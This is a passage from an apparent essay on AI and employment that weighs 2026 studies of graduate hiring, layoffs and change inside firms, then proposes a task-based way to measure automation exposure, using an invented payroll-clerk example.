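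Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for shocks to whole firms, so a general hiring freeze at technology companies can't easily explain the gap. The falls were also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. AI is therefore a plausible cause, though comparing occupations can't rule out other changes that affected the same ones.

The data for 2026 are less consistent. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July or August 2026. Their unemployment rate also didn't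 rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

These results may not conflict. If a fifth of graduates had highly exposed degrees and only their employment fell, by five percentage points, employment among all graduates would fall by one point, which a household survey could miss. The Census Bureau's result would then be a change in one group that is hard to see in the average over all graduates. Graduates who take worse jobs also don't count as unemployed.

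Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to how easily people can do an occupation's work remotely. Many jobs that AI can help with are also easy to do from home, so the two effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their result after excluding occupations that people can do remotely, which suggests remote work isn't the whole explanation.

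#### Slow changes in employment after a sudden change in demand

Several reports from late 2026 describe the same pattern of weak hiring and few layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people reported reduced hiring but few layoffs. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most firms.

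A sudden change can look gradual in total employment if employers respond by cutting hiring rather than dismissing workers. Suppose AI becomes able to do a job overnight, and employers immediately stop hiring for it but dismiss nobody. If 2% of the workers leave each month, employment is only 2% lower after one month and about 22% lower after a year. New hires drop to zero at once, so the jump would show up much sooner in monthly hiring data than in total employment.

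A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group fastest, because its members soon age out of it. If ages are evenly spread, about a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, and only new hires can replace them. A large fall in this group's employment therefore doesn't prove that AI can do only junior work.

Layoff announcements don't show a sudden surge. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that counted about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October, well below the average of about 5,000 a month, and 208,000 since May 2023. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or fail to mention it when it was the cause. In August, Goldman Sachs described the effects on hiring as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it saw them spreading beyond technology to finance, telecommunications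 and administrative services.

Pay seems to have adjusted less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the change in exposed occupations was in the number of people employed. The fall in graduates' earnings reported in the Census Bureau's paper doesn't contradict this, because it came partly from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

#### Inside firms

Some firms have changed much faster than the national figures. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an Anthropic employee worked, counting only agents that staff used interactively. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that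 their output rose as they adopted new tools.

Six agent hours don't amount to six hours of human work. Even employees in non-technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also develops the models, pays less to use them than its customers do and is growing quickly, which makes it a poor guide to how fast an ordinary firm would change.

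Krass reports that a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found that eight in ten senior executives saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity in their organisations. Executives may overlook productivity gains that employees use to finish early. But so many executives are unlikely to have missed an abrupt rise in productivity across most firms.

Together, the records suggest that demand for young workers has weakened in some exposed occupations, but that total employment and productivity haven't changed abruptly. We can't infer from these records whether AI's abilities rose smoothly, because slow adoption can hide a jump.

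### What a sound measure would report

Exposure scores would be much more useful if researchers repeatedly tested AI on the same representative sample of tasks. They could draw about 1,000 O\*NET tasks at random, favoring tasks that take up more of the nation's working hours. Testing five instances of each task, with four attempts at each instance, would produce 20,000 results per model. This is expensive when people have to judge the results, but Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 ratings.

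Every new model would attempt the same instances, which the researchers would keep secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Old models should also retake the test occasionally, with the same judges as the new ones, so that a change in how strictly people grade isn't mistaken for a change in AI capability. The researchers could also change a second, smaller sample each year to include new kinds of work, and report its results separately.

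For narrower fields, researchers would need more detailed task lists than O\*NET provides. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposes such a list for tracking the automation of AI research. A similar list for accounting could show how much of the job Barton's four tasks represent.

The results should show both the average success rate and how success varies across tasks. This invented report compares two models on the work of a payroll clerk with a 40-hour week. The test covers six tasks of five hours each.

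| Measure | Spring model | Autumn model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on tested work | 60% | 76% |
| Success on each task | 98%, 98%, 70%, 60%, 30%, 4% | 98%, 98%, 72%, 62%, 32%, 94% |
| Hours on tasks with success above 90% | 10 | 15 |
| Hours on tasks with success below 10% | 5 | 0 |
| Hours with no test | 10 | 10 |
| Average rate of superior work | 30% | 33% |
| Whole payroll runs completed correctly | 0.5% | 13% |

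The average rose by 16 points, but the median task improved by only two. Nearly all of the gain came from the last task, which went from 4% to 94%. A clerk who mainly does that task has good reason to worry, while the others will barely notice the new model. Even the full report leaves out the ten untested hours, which make up a quarter of the job.

Quality levels matter because AI's ability can jump at one level and not another. In the payroll example, AI learned to produce acceptable work on the last task, but superior work became only slightly more common. An employer who needs basic records might automate the task immediately, while one who competes on quality might wait. Mertens and colleagues already report three levels of usable work. Adding the share of output that is useful after edits would show progress before AI can work alone.

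The last row covers the tasks as one connected job. The figures are calculated assuming that each payroll run needs all six tasks and that errors are independent, but a real test should measure complete runs directly. Researchers should also record which tasks are adjacent and which need a person's approval, because both affect how much time a firm can save.

Measures of automation exposure should also cover the kind of work that remains for people. Krass describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on two occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years. Accounting clerks lost routine tasks and kept the ones that required specialised knowledge, so their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks kept simpler work, such as counting and weighing stock, so their wages fell while their numbers rose. Both occupations could have had the same exposure score, so clerks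 deciding whether to retrain would have needed a list of the remaining tasks.
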